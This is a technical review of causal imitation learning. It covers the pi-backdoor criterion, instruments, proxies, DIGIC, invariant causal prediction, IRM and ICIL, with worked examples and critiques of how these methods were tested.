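If the causal graph is known, including where the hidden variables are, it can replace the independence tests. Zhang and colleagues use a rule called the π-backdoor criterion, which removes the arrows that leave the action so that the action's own effects no longer connect it to the outcome. A set of recorded features is *admissible* if none of them is an effect of the action and knowing them makes the action and the outcome independent in the remaining graph. Zhang and colleagues prove that the graph alone guarantees a policy that matches the expert's outcomes if and only if an admissible set exists, in which case cloning on that set produces the policy.

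If all the direct causes of the expert's action are recorded and the action has no hidden confounder, those causes are admissible. Otherwise, an admissible set may lack a direct cause, and adding an informative feature to it can do harm. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* gives an example in which both happen.

A robot can reach its goal by an exposed route, which succeeds only in calm weather, or a sheltered one, which succeeds three times in four in any weather. During the demonstrations the wind blows a quarter of the time, so both routes succeed equally often. The expert takes whichever route it is facing, which is the sheltered one two times in three. The recordings omit the expert's heading and the wind, but they include a compass that shows the route the expert is facing in calm weather and the other route in wind.

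The compass would pass an independence test. The expert took the exposed route 60% of the time when the compass pointed to it and 14% of the time when it pointed to the other route. A policy that copies these rates takes the exposed route in 30% of calm moments and 45% of windy ones, when it should take it more often in calm weather. A policy without the compass takes it a third of the time in any weather.

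| Policy | Succeeds with wind 25% of the time | Succeeds with wind 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 75% | 58% |
| Cloned without the compass | 75% | 58% |
| Cloned with the compass | 72% | 52% |

The policy without the compass matches the expert in any wind, even though it never sees the heading, a direct cause of the expert's choice. The heading affects success only through the choice of route, so it acts as ordinary noise once its proxy is removed. The traffic light is different because whether the car runs a red light depends on the light as well as on the action. If the light is not recorded, no set of inputs is admissible, and also dropping the neighbouring car from the inputs would leave a policy that stops at random.

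Reweighting the recordings does not help with the compass either. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* proves that a policy given the compass learns the same response to each reading however the readings are weighted. The learned response itself is wrong, so this is not the covariate shift that Spencer and colleagues describe.

Zhang and colleagues tested the criterion on simulated highway driving, where whether a car to the left brakes depends on the unrecorded tail light and the weather, and the weather also affects the outcome. A policy that used only the admissible feature, the speed of the car in front, almost reproduced the expert's distribution of outcomes (a distance of 0.0018). Adding the left-hand car's braking raised the distance to 0.2937. An independence test with enough data would have kept that braking as an input, because it helps predict the driver's action.

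*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* reports larger experiments, in which a simulated four-legged robot has to cross a maze in wind that disturbs its compass. The wind changes after training. The expert can see the robot's true orientation, but the policies cannot. The table gives the success rates of behaviour cloning with and without the compass, for different degrees of disturbance. The expert succeeded 87.6% of the time in the medium maze and 55.9% in the large one.

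| Disturbance of the compass | Medium maze, without compass | Medium maze, with compass | Large maze, without compass | Large maze, with compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 80.6% | 47.7% | 41.5% | 18.4% |
| 50% | 81.1% | 30.6% | 39.9% | 0% |
| 85% | 81.6% | 0% | 40.6% | 0% |
| 100% | 77.9% | 0% | 39.8% | 0% |

The gap was much smaller for a humanoid robot with a disturbed vibration sensor (10.4% against 5.4% in the medium maze), which the researchers attribute to weaker confounding. Testing under the original conditions would not have exposed the problem. The researchers also trained three other kinds of policy, and the versions with the compass performed about as well as those without it when the wind behaved as it had in the demonstrations.

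Those three methods interact with the environment during training, so they are not offline, although choosing the features requires no interaction. Given the right features, two of them did better than cloning, with success rates up to 90.7% in the medium maze and 58.9% in the large one. They could recover from small errors, whereas the cloned policy drifted off course in the large maze even with the right features.

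The method does need the causal graph, which causal discovery was supposed to provide. The researchers knew where the wind acted because they had built the mazes. They warn that a missing arrow from a confounder to the action can make the chosen features invalid, and they call learning the graph from data an open problem. Zhang and colleagues show that the frequencies in the recorded data can sometimes make imitation possible when the graph alone does not guarantee it, but their method also starts from a known graph.

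### Using the distant past as an instrument

Another remedy uses an assumption about time instead of the full graph. Suppose gusts push a drone and disturb its recorded controls. Let Z be the drone's earlier speed and e the current gust, where Z and e are independent with variance 1. The current speed is S = Z + e, and the recorded action is A = 2S + e. The expert's rule is 2S, but regressing A on S gives S a weight of 5/2 = 2.5 rather than 2, because a high speed is also a sign of a gust that raised A directly.

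The earlier speed Z is called an **instrument** because it is unrelated to the current gust and affects the action only through the current speed. Its covariance with the action is 2 and its covariance with the current speed is 1, so their ratio recovers the expert's weight of 2.

*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) extends this to neural network policies. It assumes that the hidden noise is added to the expert's action and that noise values k steps apart are independent. The method first learns to predict the last k steps of a recording from everything before them. It then trains the policy on these predicted steps instead of the real ones, because the real ones contain traces of the current noise. The policy still receives a history because it contains clues about slowly changing, unrecorded things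 the expert may have known, such as seasonal demand for plane tickets.

The experiments used 40 recordings of 500 steps each to train policies for a ticket-pricing task and three simulated robots. Cloning failed whether or not it used the history, and in the pricing task it earned little more than a random policy. The new method came closest to the expert, but its advantage shrank as k grew, because the older past is less predictive of the present. These results show that the method can separate the expert's rule from the noise. They don't show that the policy survives a change of environment, because the environment was the same in training and use.

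The method works from fixed demonstrations, but the user has to supply k or an upper limit on it, and generally cannot confirm either from the data. Shao and colleagues say the method does not suit some applications, especially healthcare, where the effect of hidden influences on the action is typically not purely additive.

### Using noisy measurements without giving them to the policy

Bo and Ghassami consider a hidden cause with two proxies, a noisy measurement of it and the previous recorded state. They use both proxies in training but give the policy only the current state. They train the policy to choose the action the expert would take most often if that state were imposed on everyone, whatever the hidden cause.

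For example, suppose half of all patients are severely ill, but the recordings don't include severity. Among patients with certain vital signs, clinicians step up treatment for 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones. If everyone had these vital signs, clinicians would step up treatment for 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50% of patients. The recorded rate among patients with these vital signs is higher, because they are more often severely ill. A blood test detects severity correctly 80% of the time.

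| Patients | High blood reading | Treatment stepped up |
|---|---|---|
| These vital signs, worse an hour ago | 74% | 82% |
| These vital signs, better an hour ago | 56% | 58% |
| All patients, if given these vital signs | 50% | to be found |

Between the first two groups, the share of high readings falls by 18 points and the treatment rate falls by 24, so the treatment rate falls by 4/3 of a point for each point drop in high readings. Reducing the share of high readings from 56% to 50% therefore lowers the treatment rate by another 8 points, from 58% to 50%. This is correct, and the calculation doesn't use the patients' true severity. Bo and Ghassami prove that the same method works for more categories, with a matrix inverse in place of the slope, and extend it to continuous measurements.

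Cloning on the vital signs alone would give a rate between 58% and 82%, depending on how vital signs correlate with severity in that hospital. Cloning on the blood test as well would make the policy depend on how the laboratory calibrates the test. The 50% target depends on neither. In the original hospital, however, the target policy can agree with the clinicians less often than ordinary cloning does, because it ignores the information vital signs give about severity.

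This method also needs no interaction or expert queries, but the user must know which variables can serve as proxies. The previous vital signs may influence the treatment only through the current ones and the hidden severity, and the blood reading must depend on severity alone. Both proxies must also be informative enough about severity. If the two groups in the table had the same share of high readings, there would be no slope to extend. The user cannot fully check these conditions from the recordings because severity was not recorded.

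The target can still change if the hidden cause becomes more or less common. In a hospital where 80% of patients are severely ill, the same clinicians would step up treatment for 74% of patients with these vital signs, and no one could detect the difference from the first hospital's recordings.

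## How does the DIGIC method work, and what did its tests show?

DIGIC, which Chen and colleagues published online in February 2024, is designed to pick out the recorded features that the expert responded to. It assumes that the recordings contain all of them. In a single training run, it infers the causes of the expert's action from an inverse covariance matrix and trains a cloned policy on them.

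### From demonstrations to a mask

Training repeats these steps on one batch of demonstrations after another.

1. Join the observation and the expert's action into one list of numbers.
2. Feed this list to a neural network, which computes some extra variables. Add them to the end of the list.
3. Estimate the covariance matrix of the extended list from the batch, and invert it.
4. Read the action's row in the inverse. A feature whose entry is close enough to zero gets a 0 in the mask, and the other features get a 1.
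5. Multiply each feature by its mask value and pass the result to a second network, the policy, which predicts the expert's action.
6. Adjust both networks to make the prediction error smaller.

In the earlier Gaussian example, the driver's action was A = 2X + noise and the spurious feature was W = X + noise. The action's row had −2 for X and 0 for W, so the mask is (1, 0). The policy therefore receives X and a zero in place of W, and learns to output 2X.

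The matrix includes the expert's actions, which don't exist once the policy is deployed. DIGIC therefore computes the mask from a batch of training data and keeps it fixed during deployment.

Step 6 uses gradient descent, which needs a small change in the first network to produce a small change in the error. A mask made only of zeros and ones changes in jumps, so training requires either a graded mask or an approximate gradient. Step 4 requires a cut-off because no entry estimated from a finite batch is exactly zero. With a batch of 256 recordings, chance alone can produce partial correlations of up to about 0.12 in either direction. The entries also depend on units. Recording X in units ten times smaller turns the −2 into −0.2, so a sensible cut-off has to apply to rescaled entries.

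Covariance can also miss a feature's effect on actions that are choices rather than quantities. Suppose a controller can push left, push right or do nothing, coded as −1, 1 and 0. If a feature makes the expert do nothing instead of pushing left or right equally often, the average code stays at 0, so the feature's covariance with the action is zero. Loh and Wainwright avoid this by using m − 1 separate on/off columns to represent a choice among m options.

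Chen and colleagues' printed formula for the covariance matrix leaves out the divisions by the number of recordings, presumably by mistake. Used as printed, it would create links between unrelated features whenever their averages were not zero.

### The extra variables can change the answer

The network adds extra variables because a plain inverse covariance matrix can miss causes when the data are not Gaussian. This happens with the driver who brakes equally for drifting left and drifting right. Let D be the signed distance from the centre of the lane, and suppose the braking force is |D| plus noise. The recordings also contain the brightness of a billboard, B, which the driver ignores. The table shows the weights of D and B in the best linear prediction of the braking force when the network adds one extra variable. An entry in the action's row of the matrix is zero exactly when the corresponding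 weight is zero.

| Extra variable | Weight of D | Weight of B | Features the mask keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | none |
| \|D\| | 0 | 0 | none |
| D when positive, otherwise 0 | −1 | 0 | D |
| \|D\| + B | 0 | −1 | B |

The driver and the recordings are the same in all four rows, but only the third row gives the right mask. In the second row, the extra variable expresses the driver's rule perfectly, so D itself adds nothing. In the last row, B gets a weight because the prediction has to subtract it back out of the extra variable.

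Loh and Wainwright avoid this problem because their extra variables are products of named features, fixed in advance, so a nonzero weight on the product of two features points to those two. A variable built by a neural network can mix all the features, so a weight on it doesn't identify any of them. Loh and Wainwright's proofs cover variables with a finite number of values. They say the results extend to other kinds of variables with the right functions of those variables, but for speeds and angles those functions depend on a distribution that nobody knows beforehand.

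DIGIC also departs from Loh and Wainwright's method by giving its network the action as well as the observation. This difference seems more serious, judging by its possible effects. In Loh and Wainwright's list, no extra variable contains the variable whose neighbours they want to find. An extra variable that mixes the action with W acts like a measurement made after the action, which, as we saw, links the action to W even though the expert ignores W.

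An added variable can even reverse the mask. In the earlier Gaussian example, with all means zero, let T = 2X + W + A, and suppose the network adds the variable T + 0.027T², which is easy for a network to compute. The action's entry for X then changes from −2 to almost exactly 0, and its entry for W changes from 0 to almost exactly 1. The mask therefore drops X, the only cause, and keeps W, the spurious feature.

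### What the training rewards

Such a mask would not last long in training, because the policy would predict badly with it. The best policies in this example have the following mean squared errors.

| Features the mask keeps | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| W | 1.8 |
| X | 1 |
| X and W | 1 |

The imitation loss (the prediction error that training reduces) therefore rises when a mask drops an informative cause. Dropping W does not lower the loss when X is included. With 1,000 recordings, keeping W lowers the error on those recordings by about 0.001, because a policy can always use an extra input to fit some of the noise. If the sensor for X is imprecise, W provides useful information, as the neighbouring car did when the camera was unreliable.

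The imitation loss alone does not penalise keeping every feature, so a system trained only on that loss and free to choose any mask could keep them all, which would be ordinary behaviour cloning. The inverse covariance matrix is the only part of DIGIC that favours leaving features out, and training can reshape that matrix through the extra variables. Chen and colleagues describe training the whole system end to end to minimise the imitation loss, which does nothing to make the matrix reflect the graph.

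The method may still work in practice. Gradient descent often makes only the necessary changes, so if the matrix starts close to an ordinary inverse covariance matrix, it may stay close enough to drop features like W. Whether it does depends on how training goes, which requires experiments to find out. Theorem 1 does not establish this, and Chen and colleagues state that their analysis assumes an ideal discovery step.

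A penalty for each feature kept would break the tie between X alone and X with W. De Haan and colleagues tried something similar in 2019. Before any trial runs, they trained a policy together with a probability for each mask, favouring masks that fitted the demonstrations with few causes. They then started their search from these probabilities. This helped in the early trials with the simulated hill-climbing car, but with the hopping robot, starting from equal probabilities worked just as well. They left this stage out of the Atari experiments because it became hard to train with more features. These results give weak support for choosing masks by how well they fit.

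A more conservative design would first find the causes with one of the independence tests described earlier, then train the policy. The discovery step would have whatever guarantees the test has. Chen and colleagues say DIGIC can work with other discovery algorithms and imitation methods, but leave those combinations to future research.

### Six control tasks with added features

Chen and colleagues tested DIGIC on six tasks from OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated control problems. The policy drives a car up a hill in Mountain Car, swings up a jointed pendulum in Acrobot, and lands a spacecraft in Lunar Lander. In Hopper, Half Cheetah and Ant, it controls simulated robots with one, two and four legs.

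The tasks contain no spurious features, so the researchers added two kinds. One was a label identifying the environment the data came from. The other was a set of copies of some original variables, multiplied by a scale factor that differs between environments. The researchers trained the policies on data from only one environment, then ran them both there and in an environment with different scale factors.

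The method for making the copies comes from *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies* (Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2021). In that paper's versions of Acrobot and Lunar Lander, the expert uses the original variables, and the learner also receives copies of the last three, multiplied by a factor. The factor is 1 or 2 in the training environments and a random number between −1 and 1 in the test environment.

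A linear example shows how this can cause errors. Suppose the expert responds with 2X, and the copy in training is W = X. Gradient descent starting from zero gives both features a weight of 1, which fits the demonstrations perfectly. If the factor multiplying X in W changes to −0.5 in the new environment, the policy responds with X − 0.5X = 0.5X, a quarter of the correct response. If the copy in training was instead W = 2X, the weights are 0.4 and 0.8, and the policy responds in the wrong direction for any new factor below −0.5.

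Bica and colleagues saw the effect in CartPole, where the controller balances a pole on a cart. Ordinary cloning did well in an environment it had trained on but failed in the one with new factors. It also got worse as they raised the number of copies from 3 to 12.

This set-up meets the conditions of Theorem 1 quite well, because changing the factor or the identifier is an intervention on an observed variable other than the action and leaves the expert's rule unchanged. The theorem therefore implies that a policy with only the original variables would succeed. But the set-up also breaks faithfulness, since an exact copy makes its original redundant, so the usual theory of causal discovery gives no reason to expect that DIGIC can find those variables.

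Each evaluation consisted of 100 runs, and the researchers repeated it ten times per task. They compared DIGIC with behaviour cloning and the method of de Haan and colleagues, and included the expert and a random policy as reference points. They plotted average reward against the number of training rounds, separately for the original and shifted environments.

- In the original environment, DIGIC matched the expert in most of the tasks.
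- In the shifted environment, DIGIC generally earned more than behaviour cloning and de Haan and colleagues' method, and Chen and colleagues call the improvement substantial.
- De Haan and colleagues' method carried over better than behaviour cloning on the whole, but failed in some tasks.

The ten repeats are stronger evidence if each one trained a new policy, because the spread of the results then includes chance variation in training. If they reran the same policy, the spread covers only chance variation in the 1,000 runs, and another training run might produce a different mask and a different result. Bica and colleagues drew new demonstrations for each of their ten repeats, which is more demanding.

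### Which features did DIGIC remove?

Chen and colleagues also checked how many of the added features the mask excluded.

| Task | Scaled copies removed | Environment identifier removed |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 0 of 1 | yes |
| Acrobot | 0 of 3 | yes |
| Lunar Lander | 0 of 3 | yes |
| Hopper | 1 of 1 | yes |
| Ant | 1 of 3 | yes |
| Half Cheetah | 4 of 5 | yes |
| Total | 6 of 16 | 6 of 6 |

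The perfect score for the identifier is less impressive than it looks, because any sensible method would find no link between this feature and the action. The identifier labels the environment, and all the training data came from one environment, so it has the same value in every recording and cannot correlate with anything.

Chen and colleagues attribute the misses to the strong correlation between the copies and the true causes. That is right, but if the copies were exact multiples of the true causes, as in Bica and colleagues' recipe, with a single factor in the training data, then nothing in the recordings could distinguish a copy from its original.

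This also makes the six successes difficult to interpret. The covariance matrix has no inverse when the data contain a constant column or an exact copy, so the calculation must have relied on added noise, a small number added to the diagonal, rounding errors or a substitute for the inverse. Any of these can produce a preference between a copy and its original that has nothing to do with causes. With a small number on the diagonal, the preference again depends on units, here the copy's scale factor. Suppose again that the expert responds with 2X. If the copy is W = 0.1X, the original gets a weight of 1.98 and the copy 0.198, so a cut-off at 0.5 removes the copy. If the copy is W = 2X, the weights are 0.4 and 0.8, and the same cut-off removes the original.

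For comparison, tossing a coin to remove one feature from each pair would exclude eight of the sixteen copies on average, and six or fewer about 23% of the time. This is only a rough yardstick because the sixteen results are not independent, but the total gives no sign that DIGIC does better than chance on this kind of feature. Half Cheetah looks better on its own, but coin tosses would give four or more out of five about 19% of the time, so that isn't strong evidence either.

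The table also counts only one kind of mistake, failing to remove a copy, so a mask that removed every feature would score 16 out of 16. DIGIC could have removed some original features and still earned high rewards in the original environment, where a copy works just as well. Rewards in the shifted environment are more informative, because a policy that had lost an original and kept its copy would perform badly there. Anyone choosing a policy's inputs would want to know how many original features the mask kept in each task, since missing a cause usually does more harm than including an extra feature.

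### Where could the improvement come from?

In Mountain Car, Acrobot and Lunar Lander, DIGIC removed the identifier but none of the copies, so removing copies cannot explain any advantage it had over behaviour cloning there.

Even if the environment identifier E is constant in the training data, a network that receives it can learn to depend on it. For example, if the expert responds with 2X + 3 and E is always 1 in training, a linear policy can get the 3 from its own constant term or from a weight on E. Gradient descent changes both equally, so if they start at zero, each ends up at 1.5. In a new environment where E is 2, every action is then too high by 1.5. If E is always 0 in training, its weight stays at its random starting value and affects the actions once E is no longer 0.

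Removing the identifier solves this completely, without causal discovery. Deleting constant columns is a routine step in preparing data, and it would have given the same 6 out of 6. The most useful missing comparison is therefore behaviour cloning with the constant columns deleted. If that policy did as well as DIGIC in the three tasks where DIGIC removed no copies, the inverse covariance matrix would have contributed nothing in those tasks.

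The choice of copies may also matter. Two of the three variables that Bica and colleagues scaled in Lunar Lander record whether a leg is touching the ground. Both are zero for most of the flight, and scaling leaves a zero unchanged. If Chen and colleagues used the same three, a policy could keep all the copies as inputs and lose little performance until it landed.

Another possible source is the training procedure. DIGIC computes a mask from each batch, so a feature near the cut-off may be present in one batch and absent from the next. This resembles dropout, a standard technique that switches inputs off at random during training so that a network doesn't depend on any single one. De Haan and colleagues found that dropout on the inputs improved cloning for Mountain Car and Hopper, though clearly less than their own search did. Their tests involved endogenous shift, caused by an input that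 showed the previous action, so the result may not carry over to scaled copies.

DIGIC's tests also lack a comparison with cloning on the original variables alone, so one cannot tell whether a gap between DIGIC and the expert comes from a wrong mask or from the ordinary errors of cloning. De Haan and colleagues ran a similar comparison, which showed how much of the lost reward a perfect choice of features could recover.

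### The comparison with de Haan and colleagues' method

The method of de Haan and colleagues trains one network under many random masks, then searches for the best mask by querying an expert or running trials. Offline imitation allows neither, as Bica and colleagues also point out, so the method was not designed for this test.

Even if the search is allowed trial runs, runs in the original environment cannot expose a feature that will change only in another environment. The copy equals the original feature times the same factor in every run, whatever the policy does, so a policy earns the same reward whether it uses the original feature, the copy or both. The identifier never changes in these runs. Questions to the expert don't help either, because the situations come from the same environment. Trial runs there can expose the brake light, because its relation to the action changes as soon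 as the policy takes over.

Trial runs in the new environment would quickly expose the copies, but they would also give the method information that DIGIC never receives, and the problem would no longer be offline imitation. So this baseline's weaker results mostly reflect the difference between endogenous and exogenous shift, and are weak evidence of which method is better at finding causes. A stricter test would have compared DIGIC with other offline methods, such as a PC-style search followed by behaviour cloning, on features noisy enough for the independence tests to work.

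### Two opposite conclusions about Mountain Car

De Haan and colleagues had considered finding the causes from recordings alone but rejected the idea. They used Mountain Car, one of DIGIC's six tasks, with the previous action as an added feature. They estimated how much each feature reveals about the expert's action, measured in bits as mutual information. They then repeated the estimates with the previous state and action already known.

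| Feature | Information about the action | Information once the previous state and action are known |
|---|---|---|
| First real cause | 0.377 bits | 0.013 bits |
| Second real cause | 0.707 bits | 0.019 bits |
| Previous action (spurious) | 0.654 bits | 0.027 bits |

All three features look irrelevant in the last column, and the spurious one has the highest value. This is because the simulated car moves deterministically. Its previous position, speed and action exactly determine its current position, which therefore adds no information. The true values in the last column should be zero, and the small numbers are estimation errors. De Haan and colleagues concluded that such determinism is very common in realistic imitation problems and makes passive causal discovery (discovery from recordings alone) inapplicable.

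That conclusion seems too broad. Their test checks whether a feature matters once the *past* is known, whereas DIGIC checks whether it matters once the other *current* features are known. In Mountain Car, the position still matters when the speed and previous action are known, but the previous action stops mattering once the position and speed are known. The car's deterministic motion doesn't interfere with DIGIC's check, as long as the recordings vary enough.

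The objection applies again when the policy also receives the full previous state, because the current state is then an exact function of other inputs and the tests have the same problem as with an exact copy. The warning from 2019 therefore still holds for the many robot policies that receive several past observations. De Haan and colleagues give another example, a goal that stays the same throughout a task. Its current value is redundant given its previous value, even though the expert always acts on it.

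### What the test tasks leave out

In the six Gym tasks, the researchers added the spurious features as extra columns, so DIGIC's mask can be scored against a known answer. The problem is unusual, though, because the experts are trained networks that take the original variables as input, and a trained network generally gives every input some influence. The correct mask is therefore all the original columns. The tasks don't test whether DIGIC can detect when an expert ignores a feature that was in the recordings from the start, such as the car in the next lane.

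A program is also a more convenient expert than a nurse or a driver, who may react to something nobody recorded. Each observation is a short list of meaningful numbers, six for Acrobot and eight for Lunar Lander according to Bica and colleagues. The matrix is easy to estimate with so few features, and each column stands for one thing the expert might respond to.

A more informative test, still in Gym, could train an expert on only some of the original variables, record all of them, and then change how the unused ones behave. The unused variables would be correlated with the causes through the physics of the task, strongly but usually not perfectly, so the recordings could in principle contain enough information to identify the right mask. The test would also measure how often DIGIC drops a real cause.

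In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues combined DIGIC with a method that compares several environments, and the combination did better than that method alone. There appears to be no public code, no independent replication and no later study that compares another method with DIGIC, although the paper is almost three years old. In August 2024, the computer science bibliography dblp listed the paper only as a preprint.

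Some later work has returned to trial runs instead. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) builds on de Haan and colleagues' search. It trains a robot policy with random masks over its image features, then keeps the mask that gives the highest reward when the robot attempts the task.

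## Do several environments or trial runs identify the causes better?

DIGIC learns from recordings made in one environment, and it missed most of the scaled copies because such recordings contain no evidence to tell an exact copy from its original. Recordings from a second environment can provide that evidence, and so can trial runs of the policy.

### Features whose relation to the action changes

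If a change of environment does not alter the expert's rule, the direct causes predict the action in the same way before and after the change. By the **invariance principle**, a set of features that predicts the action differently in two such environments therefore cannot be the full set of direct causes.

*Invariant causal prediction*, which Peters and others introduced in 2016, checks every possible set of features. As *Bayesian Hierarchical Invariant Prediction* (2025) describes it, the method finds all the sets that predict the target in the same way in every environment, then keeps only the features that appear in all of those sets.

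Suppose we have recordings from the training town and from a second town, where the neighbouring lane has its own signal and the light is red 80% of the time.

| Features in the set | Expert's stopping rates, training town | Expert's stopping rates, second town | Same in both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 77% | no |
| Light L | 95% at red, 5% at green | 95% at red, 5% at green | yes |
| Neighbouring car W | 86% if still, 14% if moving | 77% either way | no |
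| L and W | 95% at red, 5% at green | 95% at red, 5% at green | yes |

Only {L} and {L, W} pass, and L is the only feature they share, so the procedure returns {L}. With enough data, the true set of causes always passes, even without assuming faithfulness, so the features common to all the passing sets can't include a spurious one.

The procedure can leave out real causes, though. If the light were red half the time in both towns, the overall stopping rate would be 50% in both. The empty set would then pass as well, and the procedure would return nothing. To confirm a cause, it needs the causes to vary between environments.

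Twenty features can form about a million sets. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) treats the search through such sets as an optimisation problem. In its simulations, the method needed considerably fewer recordings per environment to recover the causes perfectly when there were more environments.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Checking sets of features requires a list of features. *Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), which Arjovsky and others proposed in 2019, instead trains a network Φ to compute its own description of the observation. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) presents it as a problem with two levels. Let Rᵉ be the average error in environment e, and let w be the final step that turns the description into a prediction. IRM minimises

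Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ), on the condition that w is the best possible final step in *each* environment separately.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is hard to solve exactly. The usual approximation, IRMv1, adds a penalty that grows when rescaling the predictions would reduce the error in some environment.

To see what the penalty does, suppose the expert responds with 2X. The copy W equals X in the first environment and 2X in the second. If a policy uses only W, its best single weight over both environments is 1.2, so it outputs 1.2X in the first and 2.4X in the second. The penalty is positive because the policy would do better with its output scaled up in the first environment and down in the second. A policy that outputs 2X using X itself has no penalty.

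### Invariant Causal Imitation Learning

Bica and colleagues applied these ideas to offline imitation in 2021 with Invariant Causal Imitation Learning (ICIL). They assume that each observation combines a state s, which contains all the direct causes of the expert's action, with noise η, which is correlated with the action but doesn't cause it. They also assume that both parts can be recovered from the observation and that no hidden variable influences the expert. The training environments must differ by interventions on variables that aren't direct causes of the action. The state must follow the same dynamics in every environment, though the noise dynamics can vary.

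A single encoder network computes s from the observation, and each environment has its own network for its noise part. Training minimises the sum of five terms.

1. **Invariance.** A classifier guesses from s which environment a recording came from. Training adjusts the encoder to make the classifier as unsure as possible.
2. **Dynamics.** Further networks predict the next observation from s, the noise part and the action. This term is their error.
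3. **Independence.** This term is an estimate of how much information s and the noise part share.
4. **Imitation.** This is the ordinary cloning error of a policy that receives only s.
5. **Energy.** A model trained beforehand assigns low energy to observations typical of the expert and high energy to others. The policy incurs a cost if the predicted result of its action has high energy.

The last term addresses compounding errors, which choosing the right features does not prevent. When Bica and colleagues removed each term in turn on CartPole, performance dropped most without the invariance term.

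That term makes the strong assumption that the state has the same probabilities in every environment. Our second town violates it. If we draw moments equally from both towns, 62% of those with a red light come from the second, so a classifier can use the light to predict the town better than chance. Training would then push the encoder to remove information about the light, which is the one feature the policy needs. Theorem 1 allows the light's frequency to change, and invariant causal prediction requires such a change to confirm that the light is a cause.

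### How well ICIL worked

In three of the Gym tasks (Acrobot, CartPole and Lunar Lander), the learner received the scaled copies described earlier, with factors of 1 and 2 in training and random factors between −1 and 1 in the test. In the fourth task, the Atari game BeamRider, the picture was rotated ten degrees left in one training environment, ten degrees right in the other, and not at all in the test. Each method received between 1 and 20 expert runs per training environment.

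ICIL consistently scored higher in the test environments than four offline imitation methods, each tried with and without the IRM penalty. It also kept performing well on CartPole as the number of copies grew. The penalty generally did not improve the other methods' results and made training less stable. BeamRider was probably the easier test, because its upright test images lie between the two training rotations, whereas the test factors in the other tasks lie outside the training range.

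The other experiment used intensive-care records from the MIMIC-III database. The policy used 52 measurements per hour from the previous four hours to predict whether clinicians would put a patient on a ventilator. Bica and colleagues formed two training environments and one test environment of 2,000 patients each and added 20 spurious columns. Each column matched the clinician's decision with probability 0.1 in one training environment, 0.2 in the other and 0.8 in the test environment. The table shows how often each policy agreed with the clinicians in the test environment.

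| Method | Without the IRM penalty | With the IRM penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 78.3% | 79.1% |
| RCAL (cloning that also favours sparse implied rewards) | 79.0% | 78.9% |
| ValueDICE (matches the situations the expert visits) | 79.4% | 76.6% |
| EDM (Jarrett and colleagues' energy-based method) | 78.6% | 78.1% |
| ICIL | 85.5% | not applicable |

ICIL's lead is clear, since the standard deviations over ten runs were mostly below half a percentage point, but how much the extra columns harmed cloning is uncertain. A column that matches a yes-or-no decision only 10% of the time predicts it correctly 90% of the time when reversed. If the 20 columns vary independently, a policy that relied on them alone would be almost perfect in training and wrong more than 99% of the time in the test. Cloning was right 78% of the time, so either it made little use of the columns or their construction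 differed from this description. Running cloning without the extra columns would have shown how much they reduced its accuracy.

The records all came from one database, and only the added columns differed between environments. The patients' states therefore had the same distribution in every environment, as ICIL requires. Real hospitals treat different mixes of patients, and the experiment doesn't show how well ICIL works when the mix differs.

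### What a second environment adds

A second environment can distinguish a copy from its original even when one environment alone cannot. Suppose again that the expert responds with 2X, and give a linear policy the weights a for X and b for the copy, W. In the first environment, where W = X, any weights with a + b = 2 reproduce the expert's response exactly. The second environment, where W = 2X, requires a + 2b = 2. Only a = 2 and b = 0 satisfy both equations.

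No invariance penalty is needed here, because ordinary cloning on the combined recordings gives the same answer. The independence tests would also work. In the combined recordings, the correlation between the copy and its original is 0.95 instead of 1. At the noise level used earlier for near-copies, about 25 recordings would usually be enough to detect that X matters once W is known. DIGIC might therefore have removed more copies if its recordings had come from two environments.

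A feature with more copies requires more environments, because each environment contributes one equation. For example, a feature with three copies that scale separately has four unknown weights, so it requires four environments.

Two environments may also be too few when the actions are discrete, as in CartPole, where the controller can only push left or right. Suppose the expert pushes right whenever a weighted sum of the original variables is positive. Doubling every copy doesn't change the sign of that sum, so the copies alone predict the expert perfectly in both training environments and pass any test of invariance. When the factor multiplying the copies is negative, as it is in half of the test environments, a policy that relies on them pushes the wrong way every time. This may be partly why cloning failed in the CartPole test. ICIL did better, but no theorem guarantees that it will,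 and Bica and colleagues leave such guarantees to future work.

Multiple environments can also reveal unstable features that the independence tests would keep. The 20 columns in the ventilator experiment are effects of the action, because they were generated from the clinicians' decisions. They remain informative about the action even when all its causes are known, so an independence test would keep them all. The change from 0.1 to 0.2 between the training environments shows that they are unstable.

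A second environment can also expose a proxy for a badly measured cause. With the camera that gets the colour wrong one time in five, the tests kept the neighbouring car as an input, and one town's recordings gave no reason to drop it. In a second town, the neighbouring lane has its own signal, and the expert's light is still red half the time. When the camera reports red, the expert stops 77% of the time in both towns. When the neighbour is also moving, the expert stops 33% of the time in the first town and 77% in the second. The camera alone therefore passes the invariance test, while the camera combined with the neighbouring car fails it.

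This result depends on the light being red equally often in both towns. If it is red 80% of the time in the second town, a red reading is more often correct there, and the expert stops after 90% of red readings instead of 77%. No set of features is then invariant. ICIL's assumption about the state is therefore restrictive, but it can be useful when the sensors are poor.

### A spurious feature that never changes

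Chen and colleagues built DIGIC partly because environments can fail to differ in the way needed to identify the causes. In their Example 1, the action depends on only one of three features, X₃. X₁ also depends on X₃, in the same way in both environments, while X₂ has a different fixed value in each.

In traffic terms, X₃ is the light, X₁ is the neighbouring car and X₂ is the name of the town. Traffic behaves identically in both towns, so in each town the expert stops 86% of the time when the neighbouring car is standing still. Comparing the towns shows that the name is spurious but gives no reason to drop the neighbouring car. An independence test does give a reason, because the car carries no information about the action once the light is known.

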